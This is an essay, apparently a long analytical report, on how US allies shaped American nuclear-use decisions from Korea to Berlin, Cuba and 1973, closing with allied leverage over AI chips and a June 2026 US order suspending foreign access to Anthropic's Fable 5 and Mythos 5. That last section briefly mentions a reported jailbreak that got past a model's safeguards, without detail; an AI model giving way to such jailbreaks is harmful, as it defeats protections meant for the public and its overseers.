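| One isolated site inside the Soviet Union | Most likely a nuclear strike on an isolated site in the United States or another NATO country |
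| Soviet troops or 25 airfields in East Germany | A nuclear strike on allied forces or a heavy one on West Germany, and possibly general war |
| Airfields in Eastern Europe and about 100 targets in the western Soviet Union | General war |

The fourth case explains much of West Germany's anxiety. People in Washington might see an American attack on East German airfields as limited, but the agencies thought Moscow might respond by devastating West Germany. Moscow's aim would be to cause panic across Western Europe and so prevent another American strike.

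The agencies did not expect allies to accept that risk willingly. They thought some NATO members would oppose even conventional action. Those that agreed would do so because Europe's political future was at stake, and none would consider the technical details of access worth a general war. Once fighting began, pressure to negotiate would grow, and even France would probably join in. If Moscow seemed willing to talk, most members would try to dissuade the United States from using nuclear weapons.

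The agencies doubted that any European ally would approve the attacks in East Germany in advance or agree to cooperate in them. They thought no ally would approve the largest strike unless it already believed general war was inevitable. In that case most NATO members, including Britain, France and West Germany, would probably cooperate.

The agencies thought that some American allies outside NATO might try to deny the United States the use of bases, for fear of Khrushchev's threats and of opinion at home. They made no such prediction about NATO members, whose governments would know that publicly opposing an American strike might not save them from a Soviet one. If the crisis passed without general war, their opposition might also have wrecked the alliance they depended on for defence. European governments therefore had less leverage than the strength of European feeling suggests.

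These forecasts concerned a war the agencies thought unlikely. The air force's intelligence chief complained that the five cases left out nuclear options that would be more useful militarily and might affect Moscow differently. He did not dispute the forecast of allied behaviour.

East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall in August, which stopped its citizens from fleeing to the West. Khrushchev had withdrawn his deadline two days before the agencies finished their work. Kennedy never had to choose between using nuclear weapons and losing Berlin. Allied objections had not removed the nuclear options from his plans. He also had a reason of his own to put conventional force first, since a general war would have killed Americans too.

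Some European allies dreaded nuclear war but resisted changes that would have made early nuclear use less likely. Frühling and O'Neil (2017), in *Nuclear weapons, the United States and alliances in Europe and Asia*, describe West Germany's opposition to Kennedy's strategy of flexible response, which relied more on conventional forces in the early stages of a war. A long conventional war would still have wrecked West Germany, and Moscow might have thought such a war a tolerable risk.

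### The Athens guidelines

NATO ministers met in Athens in May 1962 and agreed on guidelines for nuclear use that distinguished between kinds of Soviet attack. The United States and Britain promised to consult their allies before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, if time and circumstances permitted. The promise resembled the one Truman had made to Attlee and then withdrawn, but this one covered the whole alliance and had an explicit escape clause.

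| Soviet attack on NATO | Expected response | Consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Unmistakable nuclear attack | Nuclear weapons, on an appropriate scale | Very little time for it |
| Full-scale conventional attack | Nuclear weapons if necessary | Expected, since there would probably be time |
| Smaller conventional attack that NATO could not hold | Nuclear weapons possible | Required beforehand in the North Atlantic Council |

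Allies therefore had the firmest promise of consultation for the kind of war most like a fight over Berlin, a local conflict that might grow. But the guidelines did not oblige the president to follow their advice. They also applied only to the use of nuclear weapons, not to alerts, blockades and other steps that might lead to nuclear war. Frühling and O'Neil mention another American commitment from 1962, not to change the tactical nuclear force in Europe unilaterally. It gave allies a say over which weapons stayed on the continent, where the United States needed their cooperation anyway.

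### Cuba, October 1962

Five months after Athens, American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy and a small group of advisers debated in secret for almost a week. By 21 October he had decided on a naval blockade, which he announced the next day. Macmillan received word on the night of the 21st. Dean Acheson flew to Paris to brief de Gaulle, who asked whether he had come to consult or to inform. Acheson said to inform, and de Gaulle supported Kennedy anyway.

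The blockade did not formally break the Athens promise, since it was not nuclear use, but it exposed the allies to the danger that the promise was supposed to address. The Soviet Union might have retaliated against Berlin or the American missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey, and none of the allied governments concerned had helped to choose the blockade.

The British had some influence after the decision. Macmillan spoke to Kennedy by telephone almost daily. When Norstad raised the possibility of a NATO alert on 22 October, Macmillan refused because he thought mobilisation could itself bring on war, and Norstad did not press for it. A NATO alert needed allied cooperation, but Kennedy could and did raise the readiness of the American bomber force without it.

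Concern about allies also affected the choice between a blockade and an air strike, though the United States had not consulted them. On 19 October 1962 Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs that if he attacked Cuba, Khrushchev might take Berlin, and the allies would blame trigger-happy Americans for losing it. He had other strong reasons to avoid an air strike, including the chance that missiles in Cuba would survive and hit American cities. Still, the remark is direct evidence that he weighed the danger to allies and their opinion before he acted.

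To end the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy secretly promised to remove the American missiles from Turkey. His advisers had warned that an open trade would look to other allies like selling out Turkey, so the administration hid the deal from NATO, including the Turkish government.

### The Nuclear Planning Group and the guidelines of 1969

After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States tried to give its allies a larger part in nuclear affairs without giving up control. It first promoted a fleet of missile ships with crews from several countries, but the plan failed. In December 1966 NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group, in which defence ministers could discuss strategy and plans. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy had permanent seats, and smaller members took turns. France, which had left NATO's integrated military command that year, stayed out.

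According to Frühling and O'Neil, US defence secretary Robert McNamara wanted to win Europeans over to flexible response by showing them more of American thinking. He partly succeeded, but the Europeans also challenged American claims that NATO could defend itself with conventional forces alone, and the alliance adopted a compromise strategy.

In November 1969 the group's ministers agreed on guidelines that British and West German officials had drafted for NATO's first use of tactical nuclear weapons. The ministers treated such use mainly as a political signal to convince Moscow that it had to stop. They also gave special weight to the views of the countries where the weapons would explode, those from which NATO would launch them, and those that supplied the warheads or the aircraft and missiles. West Germany belonged to several of these categories.

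Special weight did not give allies a veto. The president still had the final decision on American warheads and had to consult only if there was time. The guidelines also did not govern strikes by American strategic forces outside NATO's plans.

West Germany had more success in shaping the plans themselves. By 1973 NATO had agreed not to use ground-burst nuclear weapons, or any nuclear weapon with a yield above ten kilotons, on its own territory. Ground bursts produce much more local fallout than air bursts. Bonn also argued for striking early and far to the east, beyond German soil. It wanted to reduce the damage to Germany, not to keep the threshold for nuclear use as high as possible.

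Frühling and O'Neil attribute this influence to bargaining power. West Germany had the most important non-nuclear army in the alliance, and McNamara's strategy depended on its agreement. South Korea was on the front line too, but it had no say over the American nuclear weapons on its territory, and Washington did not publicly acknowledge them until 1975.

Consultation could not guarantee that the Americans would ever use the weapons under discussion. In 1970 Nixon told the National Security Council, "We will never use the tactical nuclears." If he meant it, he did not expect to make the decision that the allies had spent years bargaining over.

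### The alert of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. The United States supplied Israel, and the Soviet Union supplied Egypt and Syria. On the evening of 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned Nixon that the Soviet Union might send troops to the region on its own. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state and national security adviser, met senior officials at the White House that night without Nixon, who was upstairs. Shortly before midnight they raised American forces around the world to DEFCON 3, a higher state of alert.

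Kissinger telephoned the British ambassador about an hour after the alert order went out. Other allies heard later on 25 October, some of them from the news. The alert covered American forces in Europe, including those on British bases. The "joint decision" formula of 1952 did not cover the readiness of forces at those bases, and the Athens promise did not apply either.

European governments protested, and Kissinger cited urgency. He had reason to expect objections if he had asked first, because most European allies had already refused to let American aircraft use their bases or airspace to carry arms to Israel. Portugal, under American pressure, had allowed them to land in the Azores, and the airlift went ahead by that route. Allies could restrict the airlift because they controlled territory it needed, but this gave them no control over an alert that the Americans could order by message.

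The crisis eased within a day or so, when the Soviet Union accepted a United Nations force without American or Soviet troops. In June 1974 NATO leaders signed a declaration in Brussels in which they promised frank and timely consultation. They acknowledged that events elsewhere in the world could affect their common interests, but did not oblige any member to consult before an alert.

### Consultation in 2025 and 2026

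Every NATO member except France now belongs to the Nuclear Planning Group. NATO says its aircraft could carry out a nuclear mission only after the group had given explicit political approval and the American president and British prime minister had authorised it. Since NATO decides by consensus, each member seems to have a veto over missions under NATO's command, which aircraft from several European countries would fly with American bombs. The president could still order an attack by American submarines, missiles or long-range bombers without the group's approval.

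Doubts about the American guarantee have made the question urgent again. Betts argues that allies' fear of abandonment usually falls as their fear of entrapment rises, but that President Donald Trump has made it possible to feel both at once by casting doubt on American promises to allies while behaving aggressively towards adversaries.

European governments have responded by seeking a larger part in deterrence. In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy twelve F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission. The next month Britain and France declared that their nuclear forces, while independent, could be coordinated, and set up a joint steering group. These steps may reduce Europe's dependence on the United States if Washington abandons it, but they give Europeans no new power to stop an American strike. In 2026 a government that hosts American bombs can still refuse to let its own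 pilots carry them, but it cannot prevent a launch from an American missile submarine in the Atlantic.

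## How much the cases show, taken together

After Nagasaki, no president decided to use a nuclear weapon, so no ally ever had to talk a president out of that decision. This makes allied influence hard to measure. If presidents had used the bomb in some later crises but not in others, historians could compare what allies did each time. Instead, they have to judge in each crisis how much allied objections added to a president's other reasons for not using the bomb.

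The table covers the main episodes, starting with Japan in 1945. That was the only case in which an ally held a right of consent and the only one in which the United States used the bomb.

| Episode | How near use came | What allies asked | What they could withhold | What Washington did | Would another cause have sufficed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1945 | The United States dropped two bombs | Nothing; Britain consented | Formal consent | Used the bomb | Does not apply |
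| Korea, late 1950 | Officials studied it and advised against it | Consultation before any use | Political support; airfields for general war | Promised consultation, then withdrew the promise | Yes: doubtful military value, fear of a wider war |
| Korea, April 1951 | Nine complete bombs went to the Pacific | A British share in any decision to bomb China | Political support; airfields for general war | Kept the decision to itself | Yes: the expected air attack never came |
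| Korea, 1953 | The council adopted a plan that needed a year's preparation | That the war stay inside Korea | Troops in Korea; the unity of NATO | Kept the plan in reserve | Yes: the truce talks succeeded |
| Indochina, 1954 | Staff studies only | Britain: no action before the Geneva conference ended; France: air strikes | British participation, which Congress required | Stayed out | Probably: French politics, military doubts |
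| Taiwan Strait, 1955 | Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that defending the islands would require it | Nationalist withdrawal from the islands | Ratification of the Paris agreements; support at the United Nations | Played for time, then urged Chiang to withdraw | Probably: the islands' low value, China's offer of talks |
| Taiwan Strait, 1958 | The Joint Chiefs asked for authority from the outset | A diplomatic settlement | Bases in Japan; political support | Ordered conventional weapons first | Yes: risk of Soviet retaliation, success of the convoys |
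| Berlin, 1958–61 | Contingency plans included selective strikes | Britain: negotiation; West Germany: firmness without war | Troops and cooperation in Europe | Negotiated, and planned strikes with allies | Yes: danger to American cities |

In most of these episodes, the United States would probably have held back even without allies. The clearest signs of allied influence come from Indochina, where allies affected whether the United States entered the war, and the first Taiwan Strait crisis, where they affected whether it put off a fight until European parliaments had voted. These decisions matter because staying out of a war keeps the question of using nuclear weapons in it from arising.

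Britain's right of consent made no difference in 1945 because Churchill did not want to refuse. Five years later Britain had no such right, yet American officials worried much more about its opinion. The comparison is imperfect because in 1945 the two countries were fighting a world war together and, as Tannenwald (1999) notes in *The Nuclear Taboo*, the weapon did not yet carry a special stigma. Still, it suggests that a legal right mattered less than an ally's willingness to object and America's need for that ally.

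Allies rarely threatened to withhold anything, so the evidence of their influence consists mostly of American predictions about what they would do. Such predictions could restrain a president whether or not they were correct. Schwartz (2024) collects several in *When Foreign Countries Push the Button*. Dulles thought that using nuclear weapons to answer a new blockade of Berlin "would surely cost us our allies". In 1966 Freeman Dyson and other scientists wrote a report for the American government on using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They expected almost every Asian country except Thailand and Laos to condemn it, and thought Japan might abandon its treaty obligations.

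### What scholars make of the record

Dingman gives allies the smallest role. He writes that the Truman administration considered using the bomb in Korea whenever the fighting went badly, and each time decided against it, mainly for military and domestic political reasons. He adds that the administration came to see nuclear strength as a way of managing Britain as well as America's enemies.

Ordinary American opinion was not much of an obstacle to using the bomb. In July 1950 Pentagon staff officers thought that Congress and the public would demand atomic weapons if the position in Korea became desperate. In November 1951 a majority of Americans supported using them there, according to Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War*. The domestic pressures that held Truman back therefore came more from party politics than from public horror of the bomb.

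If Dingman is right, officials should have rejected the bomb before any ally objected, and should have become readier to use it as the military obstacles fell away. The Joint Chiefs' decision in July 1950 fits this well, but the spring of 1953 fits only in part. Once the chiefs had enough bombs and an agreed plan, they recommended using the bombs extensively, but Eisenhower, though inclined to use them, kept returning to the effect on NATO. Military advice also sometimes reflected political concerns. Tannenwald writes that in late November 1950 the Joint Chiefs cited world opinion as well as battlefield conditions when they advised against using the bomb except in the most compelling circumstances.

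Jones explains allied influence by America's need for British support in a general war. If so, allied objections should have counted most when a local strike might start a general war, and less once American missiles could reach the Soviet Union without foreign bases. The best evidence for this view is Eisenhower's fear in May 1953 of losing the "outposts" of American defence. Kennedy's decision to blockade Cuba in October 1962 without consulting any ally is also consistent with it.

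Showing that Britain could restrain Washington is easier than finding a decision it changed. But the published American records may understate British influence. Jones points out that when the State Department published its record of a National Security Council meeting of 29 October 1953, it left out every reference to consulting Britain about nuclear use. The absence of the subject from published minutes is therefore weak evidence that nobody raised it.

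Risse-Kappen (1995), in *Cooperation among Democracies*, argues that the West Europeans and Canadians had more influence on Washington than their power can explain. He studies the Korean War, the nuclear test ban negotiations of 1958 to 1963, and the Cuban missile crisis, all from a time when the United States was far stronger than its allies. He describes three sources of this influence. Democracies accepted a norm of consulting one another in good time, their leaders used domestic pressure as an argument in talks with allies, and officials and private groups formed coalitions across borders.

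Evidence for this view would include American officials consulting allies whose help they did not need, or treating a failure to consult as a wrong they had to correct. Kennedy's almost daily telephone calls with Macmillan during the missile crisis are a reasonable example, since he needed little from Britain that week. Truman's withdrawal of his promise to Attlee is evidence against it, because his advisers saw consultation as a burden to escape. West Germany won a say in NATO's nuclear plans, while South Korea, which was not a democracy, won none. That contrast fits Risse-Kappen, but it fits an explanation based on bargaining power equally well, because West Germany had the most important non-nuclear army in the alliance.

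*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) traces a longer process, the formation of the nuclear taboo, to four influences: pressure from social movements and international organisations, Soviet efforts to discredit American weapons, the choices of individual leaders, and the growing habit of not using the bomb. Allied publics contributed mainly to the social pressure. In Tannenwald's account, Eisenhower and Dulles campaigned to make tactical weapons seem ordinary largely to overcome revulsion at home and among those publics.

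The campaign failed. In May 1957 Dulles told the National Security Council that Adenauer's deep religious feeling led him to believe that using nuclear weapons was wrong. Dulles said the United States could not disregard such views. By August 1958 Eisenhower was saying that world opinion did more than even the new thermonuclear weapons to oblige the United States to follow certain policies. If Tannenwald is right, allied opinion could matter even in a crisis where it changed no decision, because each crisis that passed without nuclear use made the next use harder to justify.

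In her earlier article, Tannenwald explains how to test for a taboo. If only material interests mattered, officials would discuss targets, escalation and the supply of bombs. If a taboo mattered, they would also mention it as a drawback of using the bomb, or say that using the bomb was simply wrong. The minutes contain all of these arguments. But when American officials mentioned allied opinion, they usually treated it as a drawback, which supports Jones as much as Tannenwald. They worried most about an ally's moral disapproval when they might lose the ally over it.

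*Nuclear Shibboleths*, a more recent critique, rejects the simple choice between rational and moral explanations. It argues, in part, that scholars have confused the drawbacks of using nuclear weapons with the credibility of threatening to use them. Acheson raised both issues in January 1951, when he said a threat would frighten the allies without worrying the Soviet Union.

Jeremy Pressman, a political scientist who studies restraint within alliances, asks when a stronger ally lets itself be held back. A state that is much stronger than its allies can usually do as it likes if determined enough, so restraint should work best when its leaders are divided or have higher priorities elsewhere. If so, allied objections should have succeeded when Washington was divided and failed when it was united, and the cases lean this way. Eisenhower doubted that Quemoy and Matsu were worth a war, and he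 moved towards what Britain and Canada wanted. By the end of 1947 Congress and the State Department both wanted to end Britain's right of consent, and Britain gave it up in January 1948.

Jones's and Pressman's explanations work best together. Washington listened to its allies because it needed them, and their views sometimes affected what it did because Americans had doubts too.

### Allies who wanted nuclear protection

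Some allied pressure favoured nuclear weapons. Churchill opposed any promise not to use them first, and West Germany resisted a strategy that would have delayed their use. Rhee's government welcomed American nuclear weapons in South Korea. Chiang refused to leave the offshore islands, which prolonged a dispute that Eisenhower thought might require atomic weapons. Chiang probably did more to bring the United States close to using them in 1955 than Britain and Canada did to prevent their use.

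A president could not have satisfied exposed allies by renouncing the bomb, and he might have lost some of them by doing so. Their fear of war and their reliance on the American threat pulled Washington in opposite directions, and sometimes a single allied government felt both.

Blankenship (2018), in *Promises under Pressure*, argues that weak allies can sometimes extract commitments because a protector offers more reassurance to allies who can credibly threaten to leave and whose departure would harm it more. An ally could leave without renouncing its treaty, by building its own nuclear weapons or improving its relations with the enemy. The Soviet Union faced the same problem when, as Blankenship notes, East Germany pushed a reluctant Moscow into building the Berlin Wall by threatening to move closer to China.

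The United States can also threaten to abandon its allies. Studying the 1960s and 1970s, Blankenship finds that Washington reassured its allies to discourage them from seeking nuclear weapons or an understanding with Moscow. But it also got them to contribute more to their defence, especially West Germany and South Korea, which had the most to fear from abandonment because of their geography. So the allies with the most reason to fear an American nuclear war were often the least able to risk a quarrel with Washington.

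The United States could also punish its allies. In 1956 it used economic pressure to make Britain and France withdraw from Egypt, which they had invaded with Israel. *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (Dalton, 2026) discusses this episode and American efforts since the 1960s to stop other countries, including allies, from building the bomb. Those efforts made it harder for an ally to become independent of American protection.

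Some friendly states are again discussing whether to acquire nuclear weapons. Dalton names Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine as having at least some public debate on the question, partly because many of America's friends no longer consider the United States reliable. An ally that tried would face several dangerous years before it had a survivable arsenal. During that time its enemies might attack its facilities, and other states, possibly including the United States, might impose sanctions or sabotage the programme.

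### What surveys add

American officials generally assumed that allied publics would turn against the United States if it used nuclear weapons. Survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story and compare their answers, partly test this assumption.

Schwartz ran four such experiments in 2021, three in the United States and one in India. In one of them, about 800 Americans read about a nuclear strike that destroyed a terrorist group's atomic weapons laboratory and killed 1,000 civilians. Some read that the United States had launched it, and others that France, Russia or Pakistan had. Among those who read about an American strike, 53.8 per cent approved, compared with 54.3 per cent for a French strike. Approval was 14.1 percentage points lower for a Russian strike than for an American one, and 10.2 points lower for a Pakistani strike.

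Another experiment asked roughly 900 Americans to consider a strike on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians. If the United States carried it out, 53.7 per cent approved, compared with 48.9 per cent if Israel did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Support fell when people were offered an alternative. An American strike was preferred to continuing a ground war by 40.1 per cent, and about a third preferred a strike to withdrawing American soldiers.

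Schwartz gave the laboratory story to more than 650 people in India. They were no less likely to approve of an American strike than an Indian one, but less likely to approve of a Pakistani one. In his last experiment, more than 900 Americans approved less of Russian attacks whether the attacks were nuclear or conventional, so their disapproval of Russia was not specific to nuclear weapons. Schwartz had predicted that people would judge an ally's strike more harshly than their own country's, but his results contradicted this. He concludes that allies might not abandon a partner that used nuclear weapons.

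Cold War officials may therefore have exaggerated how badly allied publics would react, but the targets in the experiments, terrorists and Iran, could not answer with nuclear weapons. In the 1950s, people in Britain and West Germany feared that an American strike would provoke a Soviet strike on them. Only the Indian experiment measured foreign opinion of an American strike, and India is an American partner without a defence treaty. Schwartz also varied who launched the strike, not whether allies had approved it beforehand, which would have tested allied influence more directly.

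*Under the Umbrella* (Allison, Herzog and Ko, 2022) tested opinion in conditions closer to those an exposed ally would face. It showed 6,623 Americans, Japanese and South Koreans realistic emergency alerts about a North Korean missile attack on an American ally. Support for nuclear retaliation was low in all three countries, and it rose but remained limited if North Korea had used nuclear weapons first. Casualties among American troops stationed in the ally's country did not make Americans more eager to retaliate. Schwartz cites a similar result from the political scientist Lauren Sukin, who found in 2020 that majorities in the United States and South Korea opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even after a nuclear threat.

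These results suggest that people near a possible battlefield are wary of nuclear use even in their own defence, but they do not necessarily want to give up American protection. In August 2022, Morning Consult's *U.S. Allies Trust the American Nuclear Umbrella* reported that most of the non-nuclear allied publics it surveyed preferred an ally's nuclear protection to weapons of their own. Spain was the exception, and even there support for a national bomb fell well short of a majority. Sukin's *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* uses an experiment in Britain to examine how a believable American guarantee can also have the opposite effect from the one intended.

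Opinion also varies within countries. Michal Onderco, Tom Etienne and Michal Smetana asked Germans and Dutch people about four kinds of nuclear use by NATO, including a demonstration explosion over an unpopulated area. According to Inkstick's *Left Unresolved, Part II*, the study linked answers to political ideology. Whether a host country would cooperate in a nuclear mission could therefore depend on which parties were in power.

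American voters might not reward a president for deferring to allies. *Americans Hesitant to Use Nuclear Weapons to Defend Allies*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, reports a poll in which 72 per cent of Americans would support nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States, but only 44 per cent for one on a NATO ally. *The Politics of Alliance Cohesion (2025)* covers an experiment on 1,502 Americans that found strong support for measures against uncooperative allies, particularly economic sanctions and cuts in military aid. Americans would probably have little sympathy for an ally that closed its bases during an American war.

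### When allied pressure counted

The historical cases suggest that allied objections had influence under five conditions. These conditions come from a handful of crises, and several usually held at once, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered.

- The ally controlled something that the United States needed soon and could not easily get elsewhere. In March 1955 European parliaments had not finished ratifying the Paris agreements, and in April 1954 Congress would not support a war in Indochina without Britain. In 1973, by contrast, most European allies refused to help the airlift to Israel, but Portugal's airfield in the Azores was enough.
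- There was time to listen. Eisenhower had months to think about allied reactions in 1953 and weeks in 1955. In 1951 Acheson would not accept a delay of even a few hours after an air attack, and in October 1973 American forces went on alert before any ally knew.
- The ally's request was limited, and usually concerned its own territory or forces. Japan kept complete warheads off its soil, and Macmillan refused a NATO alert in 1962. British governments had much less success when they asked for a say over American nuclear use everywhere.
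- American officials already had doubts. Allied objections reinforced Ridgway's and Collins's scepticism about the bomb's military value, and Eisenhower's about the worth of the offshore islands. They did little to stop Truman from sending bombs across the Pacific in April 1951, when he and his military advisers agreed on it.
- The United States cared more about the alliance than about the dispute. Eisenhower could accept a compromise over Korea or Quemoy to protect NATO. No ally could have expected the same restraint after an attack on the United States itself, as Acheson had warned the British in 1951.

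## What allies can withhold from the United States in AI, as of 2026

In AI, the United States needs advanced chips from friendly countries more than anything else, and they would be the hardest thing to get elsewhere. It has the leading AI companies and most of the world's AI computing power, but it relies on Dutch, German, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies to make the chips. Several of these companies control chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain with so few suppliers that their refusal would stop the rest of the chain.

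### How an advanced AI chip is made

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, designs its processors with software that comes mostly from two other American firms, Synopsys and Cadence. It owns no chip factories, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes its chips. TSMC also makes the AI chips that Google and Amazon design.

TSMC starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon. Machines from the Japanese company Tokyo Electron coat the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coating, and a developing fluid washes part of the coating away, leaving the pattern. Other machines cut the pattern into the wafer and add thin layers of metal and insulation. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research supply much of this equipment. TSMC repeats the cycle dozens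 of times over several months.

The Dutch company ASML is the world's only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). They use extreme ultraviolet light, which the finest patterns require. A laser from the German company Trumpf produces the light by striking droplets of tin. Mirrors then direct it onto the wafer, because ordinary lenses would absorb it, and only Zeiss, another German company, supplies those mirrors. But ASML developed the light source at a subsidiary in San Diego, so even the strongest allied chokepoint depends partly on American technology.

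The finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory in large amounts. TSMC usually then combines the processor and memory in a single package.

The table shows how concentrated these steps are. The TSMC and memory figures are estimates for mid-2025 by the market researchers TrendForce and Counterpoint Research, and the Japanese figures are approximate.

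| Step | Allied or friendly supplier | Share of the world market | Alternative open to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands | All | None |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss, Germany | All | None |
| Making chips to other firms' designs | TSMC, Taiwan | About 70 per cent of revenue | TSMC's Arizona factories, Intel, Samsung |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | About four fifths | Micron |
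| Photoresist for advanced chips | Several Japanese companies | About nine tenths | A few small producers elsewhere |
| Machines that coat and develop wafers | Tokyo Electron, Japan | About nine tenths | Few |

How quickly a refusal took effect would depend on what was withheld. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, existing factories could keep using theirs for a while, but they would soon run short of ASML's spare parts and engineers. If South Korea stopped shipping memory, or Taiwan stopped shipping processors, American companies would probably struggle to equip new data centres within months.

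South Korea and Taiwan could do the quickest damage, but they also have the most to lose. South Korea relies on American troops against North Korea. Taiwan has had no defence treaty with the United States since 1980, but depends on American weapons and support against China. In mid-2025 TSMC earned about three quarters of its revenue from North American customers, so an embargo would have cost the company most of its revenue.

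### Data centres, markets and regulators

Allies could also refuse to host the data centres in which AI companies train and run their models, but for now this would do the United States little harm. Clemens Fuest, president of the German economic institute ifo, estimated in June 2026 that Europe controlled less than 5 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure, against 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). In 1950, by contrast, most of the bombers in the American war plan were to take off from British airfields.

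European sites might matter more if Europe built more of them, because American companies are short of computing power. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) cites Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, which limited its paying users at peak hours in March 2026 for lack of capacity and by May had agreed to rent computers from a competitor, xAI, for 1.25 billion dollars a month. The commentary attributes Europe's failure to build faster to high energy prices, slow planning and fragmented capital markets.

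Foreign customers are a more immediate source of leverage. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI need worldwide sales of their most advanced models to justify their valuations. A government could stop buying American models or press its companies to stop, but a boycott by one country would cost Anthropic and OpenAI little, and the country's own users would lose access to the best models.

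The European Union can also restrict AI sales in the same market by law. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model, and require the developer to restrict its sale, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

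The EU AI Act gives the European Commission something close to a right of consent over commercial AI in Europe. The Commission cannot stop a company from training a model in the United States or selling it to the Pentagon, and the act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes.

Britain's main asset is expertise. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and it helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before release. But the institute can test a model before release only if the developer provides it.

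### What Washington can withhold

American technology is used throughout the chip supply chain. TSMC's factories contain American machines, and chip designers abroad use American software. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made in other countries with American technology. In 2020 it used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. If an allied government cut off American customers, Washington could retaliate by cutting off the American parts, software and services that the ally's factories need.

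Washington also controls exports of the finished chips. In its last weeks in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced AI chips could go to some of them. According to AI Frontiers, the rule divided NATO members by putting western European countries in the top tier and much of eastern Europe in the second. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025.

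American companies also host most of the cloud services that European governments and businesses use. AI Frontiers describes the leading AI models as much less deeply embedded in European public administration than the cloud. Losing American cloud services would therefore harm Europe far more, at least for now, than losing the models. In June 2026, the United States tested only the loss of the models.

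### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which AI companies would voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. A War on the Rocks article notes that the order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls what followed a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published its framework by October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

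Within ten days of the order, the government showed that it could compel an AI company to restrict access to its models. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, its most capable public model. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it received a letter that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily sort the users of a shared online service by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

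Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reports that the order seems to have been the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips or other hardware. The letter containing the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The company said the technique had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

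The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as one of its two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Law professor Rozenshtein called it "a standardless export letter". Some observers doubted the stated motive because Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting at the time.

Many foreign users lost access. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Allied cyber defenders lost a tool that could find weaknesses in their systems before attackers did. Anthropic had also given 200 institutions in 15 countries an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to test for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models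 further strains alliances* (2026). The company said its other models were unaffected, so these institutions may have kept the preview.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points to an inconsistency. The administration had just issued a memorandum insisting that no AI supplier should be able to cut the United States off from a model important to its security. It then forced an American supplier to cut off allied governments in the same way.

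### Whether allied protests restored access

Britain first sought an exemption, with Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government lobbying the White House over the weekend after the order. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* quotes one source as saying there was "zero chance" of a British exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that officials indicated that if they relaxed the ban, they would more likely do so for everyone. Britain's close military and intelligence ties with the United States had not won it special treatment.

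The order was still in force when the leaders of the Group of Seven met in Evian, France, that week. French President Emmanuel Macron said that France would not buy American models if Washington could "flip the switch" overnight. This was one of the few times an allied leader openly threatened to withhold something. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed over-reliance on American technology and urged countries to diversify. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models, but disclosed few details.

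Washington relaxed the ban in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, but not to foreign ones. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more users, including international partners.

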